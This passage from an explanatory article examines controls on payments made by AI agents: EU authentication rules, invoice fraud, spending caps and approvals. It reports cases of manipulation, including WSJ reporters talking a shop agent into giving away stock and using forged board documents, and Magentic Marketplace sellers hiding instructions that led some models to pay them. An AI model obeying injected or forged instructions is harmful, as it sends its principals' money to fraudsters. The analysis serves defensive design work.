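EU law already requires something close to AP2's signature on a finished basket. Under the second Payment Services Directive, people who pay online must generally authenticate with two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For a remote payment, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, which is called dynamic linking. The payer must see both, and the authentication is no longer valid if either changes afterwards.

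A buyer who signs a €95 basket at a named shop can meet this rule easily. A buyer who signs a range from zero to €80 and a list of two shops has not authenticated a specific amount or payee. The rule has no exception for AI agents, so a payment in the buyer's absence has to fit one of the existing exceptions:

- A bank can skip authentication for remote payments of up to €30, until they add up to €100 or there have been five in a row.
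- The payer can put a payee on a list of trusted beneficiaries held by the bank.
- Repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee need authentication only the first time.
- Banks and processors with low fraud rates can skip it for payments that look low-risk, up to €500.
- A shop can initiate payments under an agreement that the payer has already authenticated, as with a phone bill that varies from month to month.

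The cat food would fit the first exception, and the €62 grocery order might fit the second if the bank agreed. The last exception looks most like an open mandate. Under it, the payer can also claim a refund within eight weeks if they never agreed to an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. But it is unclear whether a shop "initiates" a payment when the customer's own agent placed the order. Banks may also insist on authentication even where an exception applies, so an agent that can pay without interruption in one country or with one bank may have to keep stopping for the customer's approval in another.

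### When the payer is deceived

Dynamic linking protects a payment from changes after the payer has approved it, but it does not protect a payer who approves the wrong payment because someone has lied to them.

UK banks count this kind of fraud separately. Their trade body, UK Finance, reported that in 2024 criminals tricked customers into authorising £450.7 million of transfers, in about 186,000 cases. That was 38% of all the money lost to payment fraud that year.

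Fraud against businesses is closer to the problem facing the invoice agent. In 2024 the FBI received 21,442 complaints about business email compromise, with reported losses of about $2.8 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. Typically a criminal takes over or imitates a supplier's email account and sends new bank details. In some of these cases the criminals moved the money themselves, so not all of the losses came from payments that a deceived person approved.

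If the invoice agent reads such an email and updates the supplier's record, the approval screen will show the expected supplier and amount. The clerk can authenticate both, and the bank can confirm that nothing changed afterwards, but the money will go to the criminal. A spending cap wouldn't block the payment either if the invoice is for a normal amount.

A list of permitted payees would stop an agent from paying a supplier's invoice into the wrong account, but only if the list included bank account numbers as well as names and the agent couldn't edit it. The firm could then require someone to call the supplier, on a number the firm already had, before changing an account. There would be few approvals, each with an obvious warning sign, and people seem to do this kind of reviewing best.

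Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number of a transfer. The payer can continue despite a mismatch warning, so the check works like a soft block. An agent that prepares payments would need to pass that warning on to a person rather than handle it alone.

Fraud figures, like accident reports, don't measure what share of these scams payers catch. An agent could raise that share by checking every invoice against the supplier's past bank details, or lower it by presenting a criminal's request in the same reassuring format as all the others.

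### Anthropic's shopkeeping agent

In Anthropic's Project Vend, a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office's messaging system, while staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, did the physical work. The shop's worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

The shop's balance limited how much the agent could lose, and the loss stayed well within it. The individual mistakes were mostly of a kind that spending limits aren't designed to catch:

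| Mistake | Would a spending cap have caught it? | Would an approval have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bought metal cubes and sold them for less than they cost | No, but it would have limited how many the agent bought | Probably, if the reviewer saw the cost beside the selling price |
| Gave customers discounts and free items | No, because no payment left the account | Perhaps, though the requests would have been frequent |
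| Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | No | Only if the reviewer knew the correct account |
| Ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 | No | No, because the agent proposed nothing to approve |

Simple rules in code could have prevented the first and third problems. The shop's software could have refused any price below cost and inserted the account details automatically. Discounts are harder to control with a simple rule, since a shop sometimes has good reason to offer one, but a monthly cap on their total value would have limited the losses.

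Newer models did better in the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, and the shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic gave the agent better records of stock and costs, and made it look up prices and delivery times before quoting a customer a price.

Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but when the shopkeeper asked to treat a customer leniently, the chief executive agreed about eight times as often as it refused, and it gave out more refunds and store credit. The two agents shared many of the same weaknesses, much as the three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment shared the same misunderstanding. Both agents favored a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months later, until an employee pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. A spending cap could have limited the size of that contract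 but would not have revealed that it was illegal.

The Wall Street Journal ran a version of the shop in its newsroom that winter. Reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt. After the shop gained an AI chief executive, a reporter used forged board documents to strip the executive of its authority. The documents deceived the reviewer, as happens in payment fraud, but a fixed rule against selling below cost would still have applied.

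### Agents buying from agents

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in November 2025, is a simulated market in which AI agents for customers negotiate with AI agents for businesses and then pay them. No real money changes hands. In the main experiments, 100 customer agents shopped among 300 businesses for things such as restaurant meals and home repairs.

The customer agents tended to take the first offer that seemed good enough. Replying quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality. Some businesses in the experiments made false claims about their credentials or hid instructions in their messages. Several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, sent payments to these businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attempts. Current models are much more capable than these, so the comparison is out of date, but the attacks are still worth testing.

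A spending cap wouldn't have caught most of these errors, because a dishonest restaurant can charge a normal price. AP2's designers accept this and promise only that the mandate's conditions will limit how bad the result can be when a seller manipulates an agent into a poor purchase. A list of permitted sellers would block unknown fraudsters, but it would also defeat the purpose of an agent that searches the market for something new.

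Approval would have helped only if it brought in new information. A person who saw a restaurant's name and a $30 total would have no reason to suspect that the agent had ignored a better offer or believed a false one. The study of manipulative websites found the same problem with an agent's choice of rubbish bags. The person could judge the purchase if the approval screen listed the rejected offers and marked which of the seller's claims the agent had verified.

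### A loss from an agent's wallet

In February 2026, a stranger on social media asked Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet, for a sum worth about $300. The agent instead sent about 52 million of its own tokens, worth at least $250,000 on paper. The recipient couldn't have sold them all at that price, so the true loss was smaller.

A cap of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped this payment if the wallet's software had calculated the value in dollars. A cap on the number of tokens would have been easier to get wrong, just as AP2's mixture of cents and dollars is risky. Human approval would probably have worked too, if the screen had shown the dollar value beside the stranger's request. Cryptocurrency transfers are usually irreversible, so a check after the payment would have been too late.

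Most mistakes by shopping agents will be much smaller and harder to count. A customer who receives unwanted cat food may return it, dispute the charge or keep it. The UK and FBI figures for 2024 don't separate out payments that an AI agent started, and banks will struggle to do this while card payments carry no record of what the customer asked for. If EMVCo's framework adds that record, a bank could compare disputed purchases with the customers' requests and estimate how often agents exceed them.
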